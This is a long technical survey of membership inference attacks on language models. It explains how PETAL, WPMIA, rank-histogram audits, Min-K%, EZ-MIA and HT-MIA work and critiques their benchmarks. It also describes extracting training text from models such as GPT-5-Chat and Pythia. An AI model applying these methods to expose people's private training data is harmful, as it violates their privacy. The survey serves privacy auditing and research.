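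The weakness is that a continuation can diverge after one different word. On Pythia models and the Pile's own training and test splits, coverage had an AUC of 0.53–0.54. The average loss, which needs token probabilities, reached only 0.54–0.56. Using text alone lowered the AUC only slightly here because the loss itself contained little evidence of membership.

### Asking for one token at a time

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, avoid this with a text-only version of teacher forcing. At each position, the tester gives the model the true preceding text and keeps only the first token of its reply. Keeping more tokens per reply generally lowered the AUC.

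A single token either matches the true one or doesn't, which is crude. Their method, PETAL, also gives credit for near misses. If the true text is "We all love Donald Duck" and the model continues "We all" with "like", that suggests a higher probability for "love" than if it had continued with "hate". The steps are:

1. Use an embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers, to measure the similarity *s* between the model's token and the true token at each position.
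2. Do the same with an open model, called the surrogate, whose probabilities are visible. Fit a straight line that predicts the log-probability of the true token from the similarity.
3. Apply that line to the similarities from the target model, giving an estimated log-probability β*s* + α for each token.
4. Average these estimates over the text. A high average counts as evidence of membership.

The surrogate was GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model. The correlation between similarity and log-probability within a text averaged 0.765, which is high for such a simple measure.

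PETAL did about as well as an attack that computes the loss from the model's true probabilities. He et al. tested both on WikiMIA, a benchmark that counts old Wikipedia articles as members and articles about events after a model's release as non-members. On four open models, PETAL's AUCs were 0.64 (Pythia), 0.62 (OPT), 0.58 (Llama 2) and 0.60 (Falcon). The loss attack's AUCs were the same except on OPT, where it scored 0.61. Older text-only attacks, which check whether the output stays similar when the prompt changes slightly, scored close to 0.5. On two fine-tuned models, PETAL reached 0.87 and 0.74, both within 0.01 of the loss attack.

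There is a catch in step 2. In the paper's pseudocode, the tester fits a new line for each text. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the points it fits, so the final estimate for a text equals

$$\overline{\log p}_{\text{surrogate}} + \beta\,(\bar{s}_{\text{target}} - \bar{s}_{\text{surrogate}})$$

The first term is the surrogate's average log-probability for the text, which doesn't depend on the target model. A text that is easy for GPT-2 XL to predict therefore gets a higher membership score, whatever the target trained on. He and colleagues chose GPT-2 XL partly because its training data excludes Wikipedia, so the surrogate's own memorisation shouldn't matter much. But the score still includes the text's difficulty, which calibration would try to remove. This term may account for some of the close agreement with the real loss.

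### Estimating word probabilities from samples

PETAL takes one reply at each position. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) introduces WPMIA, which takes many replies at each position and so needs no surrogate model. WPMIA builds on *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026), which also repeatedly samples the next word after each prefix of the true text. Both sample whole words because the tester may not know how a commercial model splits text into tokens.

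The obvious estimate of a word's probability is the share of samples in which it appears. With ten samples, however, a word with a true probability of 2% fails to appear at all 82% of the time. WPMIA therefore also gives partial credit to similar words. For a true word *x* and samples *x̂*<sub>1</sub> to *x̂*<sub>M</sub>, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x, \hat{x}_j) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

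Here cos is the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings, which is 1 for identical words, and τ controls how quickly the credit falls as similarity decreases. With τ = 0.2, an exact match counts as 1, a word with similarity 0.8 counts as 0.37, and a word with similarity 0.5 counts as 0.08. These estimates need not add up to one over the vocabulary, so they aren't true probabilities, but they vary less than raw counts. WPMIA averages their logarithms over the text.

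On its own, this average is a weak signal. For Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the length of the text. The large gain comes from a further step, in which the tester repeats the whole procedure twice, once with several known non-members placed before the text and once with several known members. If *L*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>non</sub> and *L*<sub>mem</sub> are the average log-probabilities with no added text, with the non-members and with the members, the score is

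$$S = \frac{L_{\text{non}} - L_{\text{mem}}}{L_0}$$

A text with *L*<sub>0</sub> = −2.0, *L*<sub>non</sub> = −2.6 and *L*<sub>mem</sub> = −2.1 has a score of 0.25, and a higher score means the text is more likely a member. Niu and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text disrupts the model's predictions more when placed before a member than before a non-member. This step raised the AUC to about 0.85, compared with 0.60–0.65 for the average loss computed from real probabilities.

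Another possible explanation is that the score measures whether a text resembles the known members or the known non-members. In WikiMIA, the known non-members are recent articles and the known members are old ones. A language model's predictions depend on the style and subject of the preceding text, so a recent article should be easier to predict after another recent article, and an old article after another old one. The score could therefore separate the two groups even if the model had trained on neither.

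When Niu and colleagues used correctly labelled examples of GitHub code as the added text, the AUC for 32-word Wikipedia texts fell from 0.85 to 0.57. This supports the explanation that the examples work by showing the model what each group looks like.

The other comes from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes its members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test splits. On its Wikipedia texts, WPMIA had an AUC of 0.655 and the average loss had 0.664. Averaged over all seven kinds of text, the figures were 0.731 and 0.744. So WPMIA's large advantage over the loss disappeared once the two groups no longer came from different periods. (This version of MIMIR applies the overlap filter described earlier, which inflates the AUCs, but both methods faced the same texts.)

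Synthetic examples worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75, so the tester can do without known members. That helps in practice, but it doesn't show whether WPMIA detects membership or some other difference between the two groups. Running WPMIA on a model trained on neither group would test this directly. If the AUC stayed high, the signal could not come from membership.

### Results on commercial models

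These methods matter most for commercial models, which often hide their probabilities. Outsiders also don't know what those models were trained on, so all the studies had to assume which texts were members. The table shows how each study chose them.

| Study | Model | Assumed members | Assumed non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallinan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after 1 March 2024 | 0.84 |
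| Hallinan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Article summaries as of the end of 2016 | The same summaries after edits in 2024 or later | 0.57 |
| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after 1 March 2024 | 0.67 |
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | Wikipedia events from 2015–16 | Events from March–September 2025 | 0.91 |

The assumption about members is reasonable, because Wikipedia is a standard source of training data. He and colleagues add that earlier models from the same companies are known to have trained on it. The assumption about non-members is riskier, because it fails if a model's training data includes later text than the tester thinks. Yi and Li created the set in the last row partly for this reason. The oldest Gemini model still available to them had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so it had probably trained on the non-members in the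 previous set.

Even if every label is right, the groups differ by date. This especially affects text-only tests because a model can't give the right names and places in an article about an event missing from its training data, so its continuations will overlap less with the real article. It may do much better on a Wikipedia article about a 2015 event if its training data included newspaper coverage of the event, without including the article itself.

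The first two rows suggest how much this matters. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles to keep the subjects similar, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.57 for GPT-4 and from 0.83 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. This comparison may be too hard, since a model could have trained on other versions of an article that share sentences with the one from 2024. Hallinan and colleagues tried to limit this overlap by keeping only articles with substantial edits.

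On some models, coverage's AUC barely changed between the two tests. On the largest LLaMA model it was 0.64 in both, while the AUC of the average loss fell from 0.74 to 0.57. On GPT-3.5 Instruct, coverage's AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. Matching exact runs of words may therefore detect some real memorisation that the average loss misses, at least in these two models.

Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models resist membership inference better, and see a possible trend towards stronger privacy protection. The comparison of article versions fits this conclusion, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the GPT-3.5 models. But they scored much higher in the test split by date, so the conclusion depends on which test one trusts.

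In its main result, WPMIA found 22.1% of members for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.3% for GPT-5-Chat, an average of 42.0%, at a false positive rate of 5%. If the labels and the method were sound, that would be a strong result for a test that uses only text. At the average detection rate, precision would be 89% if half the texts were members and 48% if one in ten were.

But the labels are based on dates, and the method relies on examples from the same two periods. The test was also small, with 113 texts left in each group after the tester set aside seven of the original 120 as examples. An FPR of 5% means about five wrongly flagged texts, so the true rate at that threshold could easily be 2% or 10%.

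It was also expensive. Each word needed ten samples under each of three conditions, so testing texts of about 32 words each took nearly 240,000 requests. This cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, or about a dollar per text, and $78 for Gemini. PETAL needs only one short reply per token, which He et al. estimate costs $0.003 for a 128-token text on GPT-3.5 Instruct.

None of these methods would have solved Bob's problem directly, because they need a model that continues whatever text the tester supplies. Alice's service accepts a German sentence and returns a finished translation, so Bob couldn't give it the first half of the English reference and ask for the next word.

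## Ranking the correct word

Bob's task gets much easier if Alice's service also lists the candidate words at each position in order of probability. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, based a membership test on the rank of the correct word. They wanted people to be able to check whether a company had trained on their messages or comments, partly to help enforce the EU's data protection law. In their test, a member is therefore a user whose texts were in the training data, not a single text.

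### From ranks to a verdict

The auditor needs the user's texts, the target model's ranked output, and a separate collection of texts for training reference models. The audit works as follows:

1. Train ten reference models, each on a random half of the users in the separate collection.
2. Query each reference model with the texts of every user in that collection, and record the rank of the correct word at each position.
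3. Sort each user's ranks into a histogram, which counts how many fall into each of a fixed number of equally wide bins.
4. Label each histogram "member" or "non-member", and train a linear classifier to separate the two.
5. Query the target model with the texts of the user in question, build the same kind of histogram, and apply the classifier.

The paper gives the example of translating "I love you" as "Je t'aime". If the model ranks "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th at the next position, the auditor adds 2 and 213 to the list of the user's ranks. With bins 100 ranks wide, 2 would go into the first bin and 213 into the third. The histogram combines the ranks from all of a user's texts and doesn't record word order.

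The audit relies on teacher forcing, so the service has to let the auditor supply the correct preceding words.

### Perfect scores on small models

Song and Shmatikov tested three tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit comments, translating TED talks from English to French, and writing replies in film dialogue. The target models were small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The Reddit model was a one-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The other two were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one LSTM encodes the input and another produces the output. Training made 30 passes over the texts of 300 users for each model, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

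With the full ranking and unlimited queries, the audit correctly classified all 300 members and 300 non-members in each of the three tasks, with an AUC of 1. Finding no false positives among 300 non-members is still compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 1%. The auditor didn't need to know how the target was trained. With reference models of a different type, with different sizes and training settings, the AUC was still between 0.981 and 0.998.

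Song and Shmatikov stress that the target models were not overfitted, because their accuracy was about the same on training texts and fresh ones. The table lists these accuracies and the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average per-token loss. The last column gives the difference in perplexity as a difference in loss.

| Task | Accuracy, training / fresh | Perplexity, training / fresh | Extra loss per word on fresh text |
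|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 18.4% / 20.6% | 102.2 / 113.1 | 0.10 |
| TED talks | 58.7% / 53.5% | 6.4 / 10.3 | 0.48 |
| Film dialogue | 28.3% / 26.4% | 45.6 / 61.1 | 0.29 |

They are right if overfitting is measured by accuracy, at least for Reddit and film dialogue, but this is less clear if it is measured by loss. In the fine-tuned Pythia model described earlier, training lowered the loss of members by only 0.06 more than that of non-members, and the gap on TED talks is eight times as large. With over a hundred sentences per speaker, the average loss might also have identified members very well. Song and Shmatikov didn't test this because their auditor can't see probabilities. The perfect scores show that ranks are enough to audit these models, but not that they work better than losses.

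### What accuracy conceals

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the correct word first. Suppose a member wrote "I blamed my landlord". The model might rank "landlord" 600th as the next word after "I blamed my", then 150th once it has trained on that comment. If "friend" ranks first both times, the prediction is wrong both times and accuracy does not change.

Song and Shmatikov found that training had this effect mainly on less common words. The commonest 20% of the vocabulary, or 1,000 words, made up 86.9% of the Reddit training text, 89.5% of the TED talks and 93.1% of the film dialogue. The probabilities of these words were distributed almost identically in training texts and fresh ones. The other 4,000 words had noticeably higher probabilities in training texts, and the gap in rank was much bigger for less frequent words. ("Rare" is relative here, because a single placeholder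 replaced every word outside the commonest 5,000.)

Common words therefore dominate the average loss while providing almost no evidence of membership. If the whole gap of 0.10 on Reddit came from the 13% of words that are less common, the gap on those words would be about 0.8, and training on a text would have roughly doubled their probability.

The equally wide bins probably help as well. Suppose a word's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. Doubling the probability then lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the word moves from rank 2 to rank 1 or from rank 1,000 to rank 500. With bins 50 ranks wide, the first move leaves the histogram unchanged, while the second shifts the word by ten bins. The histogram therefore mostly reflects changes in rare words.

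As a further check, Song and Shmatikov switched off a random subset of the network's internal units and measured accuracy on the training texts. Accuracy fell faster for less common words than for the most common 10%. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised the less common words. This is weaker evidence, because predictions of uncommon words might be easier to disrupt even if the model had learned them from general patterns.

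### Rare words, more users and imperfect texts

Choosing texts with rare words greatly reduces the number of queries an audit needs. With randomly chosen texts, the audit did poorly with fewer than eight queries. When the auditor instead chose the texts whose words had the lowest total frequency, one query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight gave almost perfect results. Because this rule adds up the word frequencies, it favours short texts as well as rare words. The best single query is probably a short comment with an unusual word in it.

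The audit gets harder as the number of users in the training data grows. On Reddit, every measure stayed at 0.95 or above with up to 1,000 users. With 4,000 users the AUC was still about 0.9, but precision had dropped below 80%, and with 10,000 users performance fell much further. Song and Shmatikov expected the audit to fail with tens or hundreds of thousands of users, and they note that some commercial models train on data from millions of users.

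A real auditor may also not know which of a user's texts the developer used. When half of the texts in the audit were not in the training data, the classifier missed nearly every member among the TED speakers, although the AUC stayed high.

Something similar happened when Song and Shmatikov machine-translated the Reddit comments into Japanese and back. One comment about sugary snacks came back containing "big fat candy and and handling of grief". The AUC was still 0.86 with Google's translator and 0.78 with Yandex's, so the evidence did not depend entirely on exact wording. But the classifier identified only 17% and 1% of members, respectively, because it had learned its threshold from clean texts. An auditor who expects messy data would need to train the classifier on similar data.

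### Shortening the list

Few services show a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Song and Shmatikov therefore repeated the test with shorter lists and added a count of how often the correct word was missing from the list. The table shows the AUC.

| Words shown at each position | Reddit | TED talks | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.785 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.973 | 0.660 |
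| 100 | 0.788 | 0.981 | 0.714 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.975 |

With one word shown, the histogram contains only the number of correct and incorrect top predictions, which is the model's accuracy on that user. The top row therefore shows how well a test based on accuracy works. On Reddit, its result is hard to distinguish from guessing with a few hundred users, while showing 500 words makes the test nearly perfect on the same kind of model. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that ranks contain information about membership that accuracy does not.

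Translation needs a much shorter list. Song and Shmatikov conclude that translation models memorise more, and the gap in loss supports this. But the English sentence also largely determines the French words, so even an uncommon word will often rank high enough to appear in a short list.

The audit also worked when the reference models were trained on very different material from the target model: Wikipedia for a target trained on Reddit, European Parliament proceedings for TED talks, and technical support chats for film dialogue. With 500 words shown, the AUC was 0.992, 0.988 and 0.969, respectively. With short lists, the threshold no longer transferred, and at 50 words on Reddit the classifier labeled nearly everyone a member.

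Current services return far fewer than 500 candidate words. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, cite a limit of 20 tokens in OpenAI's chat interface. That is 0.04% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, whereas 500 words was 10% of the vocabulary in the 2019 experiments. If a service returns only the top token, an auditor either works under the conditions in the table's first row or has to estimate the missing probabilities, as He and colleagues do.

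Providers have reasons to keep lists short. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) write that access to token probabilities has become increasingly rare, presumably because outsiders can use them to reconstruct part of the model. They show that outsiders can approximately reconstruct the model's final layer from a full ranking, even without probabilities.

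They also argue for showing rankings of moderate length, which would let outsiders verify which model produced an output without exposing its weights. In one test, distinguishing the open model Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version required the top 2,481 tokens. A service that published lists that long would also give auditors many of the lower ranks they need.

### A model trained with differential privacy

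Differentially private training limits how much any one user's data can change the model, usually by capping each user's contribution and adding noise. Song and Shmatikov trained a Reddit model this way on data from 5,000 users, and the audit did no better than guessing. The audit had an AUC of about 0.9 on a model trained without differential privacy on 4,000 users, so the number of users doesn't explain the difference.

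The formal guarantee doesn't explain it either. Two numbers, ε and δ, set its strength, and they imply a limit on any membership test:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Here ε was 4.129 and δ was 0.0001, so at a false positive rate of 1% the guarantee still allows a test to find up to 62% of members. This audit found far less leakage than that.

The more likely reason is that the model had learned very little about rare words. It predicted 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on only 100 users. For the rarer half of the vocabulary, the correct word's rank stayed around 3,000 in both training texts and new texts, worse than the average of 2,500 for a random order. A model that almost never predicts rare words can't reveal much about its training texts through them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a private model could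 learn rare words well and still pass the audit.

### Why Bob failed on single sentences

One word per position gives an AUC of 0.785, whereas the classifiers of Hisamoto and colleagues were right about half the time on translated sentences. The results may differ because the two experiments differ in what the tester receives, how much text each verdict covers, and how the model was trained.

Hisamoto and colleagues consider it more realistic for the tester to see only the model's output sentence. By contrast, even in the most restricted version of the 2019 audit, the auditor learns the model's top word at each position of the correct translation.

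The amount of text matters at least as much. The TED collection has about 117 sentences per talk, and the audit combines all of a speaker's sentences into one decision. If each sentence provides independent evidence of equal strength, the separation between members and non-members grows with the square root of the number of sentences. An AUC of 0.785 per speaker then corresponds to only about 0.53 per sentence, at which a tester would be right about 52% of the time. The AUC of 0.988 from lists of 500 words corresponds to about 0.58 per sentence. If the evidence from a speaker's sentences is correlated, a single sentence provides more evidence than these figures suggest.

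Alice's model was also much less likely to memorise its training data than the TED model. It was a six-layer Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on 10.1 million sentence pairs, while the TED model made 30 passes over roughly 35,000. Given weaker memorisation, less access and only one sentence, the 2019 findings would predict a result near 50% for Bob.

The rare-word queries come closest to testing single texts, since one query gave an AUC of at least 0.8. But the auditor picked that text from everything the user had written, whereas Carol picked Bob's sentences at random.

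### Single files of code

Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, applied rank histograms to individual Python files. A file is much longer than a sentence, so it provides many ranks. They also replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. The table compares their method with a threshold on perplexity, which is equivalent to a threshold on the average loss.

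| Target model | Source of non-members | AUC from ranks | AUC from perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Same collection as the members | 0.902 | 0.776 |
| CodeGPT | GitHub repositories from 2023 or later | 0.804 | 0.717 |
| CodeGen | GitHub repositories from 2023 or later | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| StarCoder | GitHub repositories from 2023 or later | 0.584 | 0.388 |

The LSTM result is the most useful, because members and non-members came from the same collection and both tests used the same model. Ranks did much better than perplexity, which suggests that averaging the loss discarded part of the evidence. Some of the advantage may come from the trained classifier instead of the ranks, since the perplexity test had no reference models. A classifier trained on histograms of the losses would have separated the two explanations.

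One example shows the same kind of rare-word effect as in 2019. The LSTM ranked the token "StringIO" first in a file it had trained on, but 114th and 6th in a file it had not. Choosing rare tokens again reduced the number of queries needed. Querying 20 rare tokens gave an accuracy of 81.4% on the LSTM, almost as good as the 82.0% from 160 random ones.

The test did little better than guessing on two larger models, CodeGen and StarCoder. On CodeGen, the classifier flagged 98% of members, but only 52% of the files it flagged were members. Wan and colleagues attribute the failure to how well these models generalise after a single pass over a huge dataset. They found that rare tokens had only slightly higher probabilities in CodeGen's training files than in other files.

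Even the modest AUCs in the last three rows are hard to interpret, because the non-members are newer than the members. StarCoder's perplexity AUC of 0.388 shows that the two groups differ in difficulty, since the files it had trained on were usually harder to predict than those it had not trained on.

### Just below the top prediction

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) and *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) both find that the effects of fine-tuning a language model are clearest where the model fails to rank the correct token first or gives it a low probability. Both use probabilities instead of ranks, but the effect is the same one that Song and Shmatikov described.

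Chen and Shokri measure how often a model comes close to reproducing a training text. They take the last *n* tokens of the text and count how many are not the model's top prediction given the true text before them. If this count, *k*, is zero, choosing the most likely token at each step reproduces the passage exactly, and if it is one, doing so takes a single correction.

They applied this to the last ten tokens of 7,000 texts from the training data of Pythia-6.9B. Only 10.5% had a *k* of zero, and another 18.7% had a *k* of one or two. The average *k* fell as models got larger, and it was lower for code and mathematics than for prose.

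When the correct token did not rank first, it was usually still near the top of the 50,000-token vocabulary. Depending on the kind of text, it ranked second in 22–37% of these cases and in the top 20 in 72–82%.

Chen and Shokri use these near misses to extract training text. They divide the target model's probability for each of the top 20 tokens by an adjusted probability from a much smaller reference model, and choose the token with the highest result. If the target gives a generic word 0.40 and the correct word 0.35, but the reference model gives them 0.50 and 0.02, the generic word scores 0.64 and the correct one 1.32. This method reproduced about 9% of the ten-token passages with one miss, and almost none with two. It also failed on about 13% of the passages that can be reproduced by choosing the most likely token, so the net gain was small at best.

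The paper describes every passage with a *k* above zero as partially memorised, which goes too far. All the texts were members, and a good language model also ranks many correct tokens first or near the top in texts it never trained on. A low *k* for code may only mean that code is easy to predict. Whether these ranks reveal membership depends on how much lower *k* is for members than for comparable non-members, which the paper doesn't measure.

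*Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) used language model agents to invent and test new attacks. One of the agents' designs adds noise to a model's raw scores and checks whether the ranking of tokens stays the same. On models that take both images and text, the best design for one dataset reached an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.594 for an attack designed by people. But a classifier that used only the images, without querying the model, reached 0.796. The members and non-members were different kinds of images, so the 0.752 is not evidence that stable rankings reveal membership.

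Chen and Shokri's measure would be easy to test properly. Their texts come from MIMIR, so someone could count *k* for its non-members too.

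## Scoring and selecting individual tokens

In the invented example of a 200-token text, a tester who knew which ten tokens carried the evidence raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.71. A real tester doesn't know this and has to pick the tokens by a rule. The rules in this section all need token probabilities, and the better ones also need a second model for comparison.

### The least likely tokens

The simplest rule keeps the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as Min-K%, on the idea that an unfamiliar text will usually contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a training text will contain fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely *k*% of tokens:

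$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *S* is the set of those tokens and *x*<sub><*t*</sub> is everything before position *t*. A higher score means the text is more likely to be a member.

Some positions are hard in any text, though. After "her name was", even the likeliest name has a low probability. Min-K%++, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this by first standardising each token against the model's own prediction at that position:

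$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

μ<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn at random from the model's prediction at position *t*. A *z* near zero means the true token was about as surprising as such a token is on average. The tester then averages the lowest *k*% of the *z* values.

The table applies both rules to ten invented tokens from the middle of a hospital note. The expected loss is −μ<sub>t</sub>.

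| Token | Loss | Expected loss | σ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| nurse | 4.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| gave | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| her | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −1.54 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| mg | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| of | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| furosemide | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
| at | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| noon | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

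With *k* at 30%, Min-K% averages "furosemide", "nurse" and "40", for a score of −4.47. Min-K%++ drops "nurse", because the model expected a high loss there anyway, and takes "her" instead. The loss on "her" is moderate, but the model had given most of its probability to "him". The score is −0.81. (Jawad and colleagues describe a variant that standardises the tokens but still picks them by raw probability, which would give −0.20 here.)

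Neither rule works well on fine-tuned models. In nine tests by Ilić and colleagues, described below, Min-K%++ had a lower AUC than the plain average loss every time, and it identified only 1.3–4.2% of members at an FPR of 1%. Both rules use only the target model, so they can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of earlier training.

### Why correct predictions are weak evidence

Most fine-tuned models start from a public base model. A tester who has the base model can measure how much fine-tuning changed each token's log-probability:

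$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Averaging δ over the whole text gives an ordinary calibrated loss, with the base model as the reference. Two methods from 2026 instead use only the tokens that the target model predicts badly.

Training affects poorly predicted tokens more than well-predicted ones. Each training step adjusts the raw scores that the model assigns to the possible next tokens, and the adjustment to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability. The adjustment is therefore 19 times as large for a token at 0.05 as for one at 0.95. The well-predicted token also has little room to improve. Raising its probability from 0.95 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.05, whereas going from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers it by 0.69. Training doesn't directly adjust the scores of tokens in non-members,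 so their probabilities change only through what the model learns from other texts.

Ilić and colleagues counted how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and found that, where the fine-tuned model's top prediction was wrong, the correct token had moved up in 69.1% of cases for members and 51.8% for non-members. Where the top prediction was right, the figures were 32.1% and 27.8%. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 on news and in a code model. The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast between wrong and right predictions, because a token that the base model already ranked first can't move up.

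Using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly can discard the text's best evidence of membership, which may be a token that training turned from a wrong prediction into a right one. In a smaller test with GPT-2 XL, incorrectly predicted tokens gave an AUC of 0.895 and correctly predicted tokens gave 0.797, so correct predictions also hold considerable evidence, though less.

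### EZ-MIA

The method of Ilić and colleagues, EZ-MIA ("EZ" for error zone), takes one pass through each model:

1. Compute δ for every token in the text.
2. Keep only the positions where the target model's top prediction is wrong.
3. Add up the positive values of δ to get *P*, and the sizes of the negative ones to get *N*.
4. Use *P*/*N* as the membership score.

Suppose the target model got six tokens in the hospital note wrong. Compared with the base model, its loss was lower by 1.4 on "furosemide", 0.9 on "40", 0.5 on "nurse" and 0.2 on "gave", and higher by 0.2 each on "her" and "noon". The decreases add up to *P* = 3.0 and the increases to *N* = 0.4, so the score, *P*/*N*, is 7.5. The ratio stays the same if every change is ten times as large, which keeps texts with volatile predictions from dominating the ranking.

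Ilić and colleagues used three datasets: WikiText (Wikipedia articles), AG News (short news items) and XSum (BBC articles). Each had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all exactly 128 tokens long. They fine-tuned the models for up to three passes over the training data. They trained all the weights of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For the larger GPT-J and Llama 2, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

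The table compares EZ-MIA with the two strongest baselines. Reference loss is the average of δ over all tokens. SPV-MIA measures how much a text's probability changes when the tester paraphrases it, and calibrates this with a model fine-tuned on the target's output. SPV-MIA needs about 42 passes per text. The other baselines were the plain loss, Min-K%++ and Zlib, which divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

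| Data | Model | Reference loss, TPR at 1% FPR | SPV-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | GPT-2 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| WikiText | GPT-J | 2.7% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| WikiText | Llama 2 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| AG News | GPT-J | 3.1% | 21.6% | 42.6% | 5.7% |
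| AG News | Llama 2 | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% | 14.6% |
| XSum | GPT-2 | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| XSum | GPT-J | 6.2% | 5.6% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| XSum | Llama 2 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The comparison with reference loss matters most because both methods use the same two models and the same token probabilities, and differ only in how they summarize them. On GPT-2 and WikiText, the share of members found rises from 5.2% with reference loss to 66.3%. This is strong evidence that averaging the token losses obscures information about membership, at least in fine-tuned models.

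It's less clear which part of EZ-MIA accounts for its performance. Ilić and colleagues compared several ways of combining the changes, using only incorrectly predicted tokens. The ratio had an AUC of 0.895, the plain average 0.877, and the share of tokens whose probability rose 0.904. They reported only AUCs here, so the large gain at low FPRs could come from choosing the tokens or from using a summary that a few extreme tokens can't dominate.

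LoRA seems to protect the training data well. On XSum, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members at an FPR of 1% when all of GPT-2's weights were trained, but 1.5% with LoRA. For Llama 2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the way a model is fine-tuned matters more than its size. That may be right, but they used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for both methods. This rate was five times the one Jawad and colleagues chose when they trained all the weights of a similar-sized Llama model. Some of the gap may reflect how much training changed the model.

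EZ-MIA did badly on emails from the energy company Enron. Against a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, it found only 3.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, barely more than reference loss (2.7%), even though its AUC was 0.886. Emails quote and forward one another, so some non-members may have been near-copies of members. A few such non-members at the top of the ranking would sharply lower the TPR at that FPR while hardly affecting the AUC.

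EZ-MIA is also more likely to wrongly flag short non-members. When Ilić and colleagues let the length vary, the non-members it flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has few errors to add up, so *P*/*N* can be large by chance.

### HT-MIA

HT-MIA ("hard tokens"), from Jawad and colleagues, chooses tokens by their probability under the target model, whether or not the top prediction was right. It takes the *K* least likely tokens and computes the share for which the target gives a higher probability than the base model:

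$$\text{HT}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in S_K} \mathbb{1}\left[p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

*K* is a fifth of the number of tokens in the text, but at least 20 and at most 30. In the ten-token example, if *K* were 5, the selected tokens would be "furosemide", "nurse", "40", "gave" and "her". Four of these five rose, so the score would be 0.8.

Since the score counts tokens, it can take only *K* + 1 values, which makes a small *K* useless at low FPRs. In a test on GPT-2 with a *K* of 5 or less, HT-MIA found almost no members at an FPR of 1%. If each token in a non-member had only a 50% chance of rising, all five would still rise in 3% of non-members, so even a threshold at the highest possible score would flag more than 1% of them.

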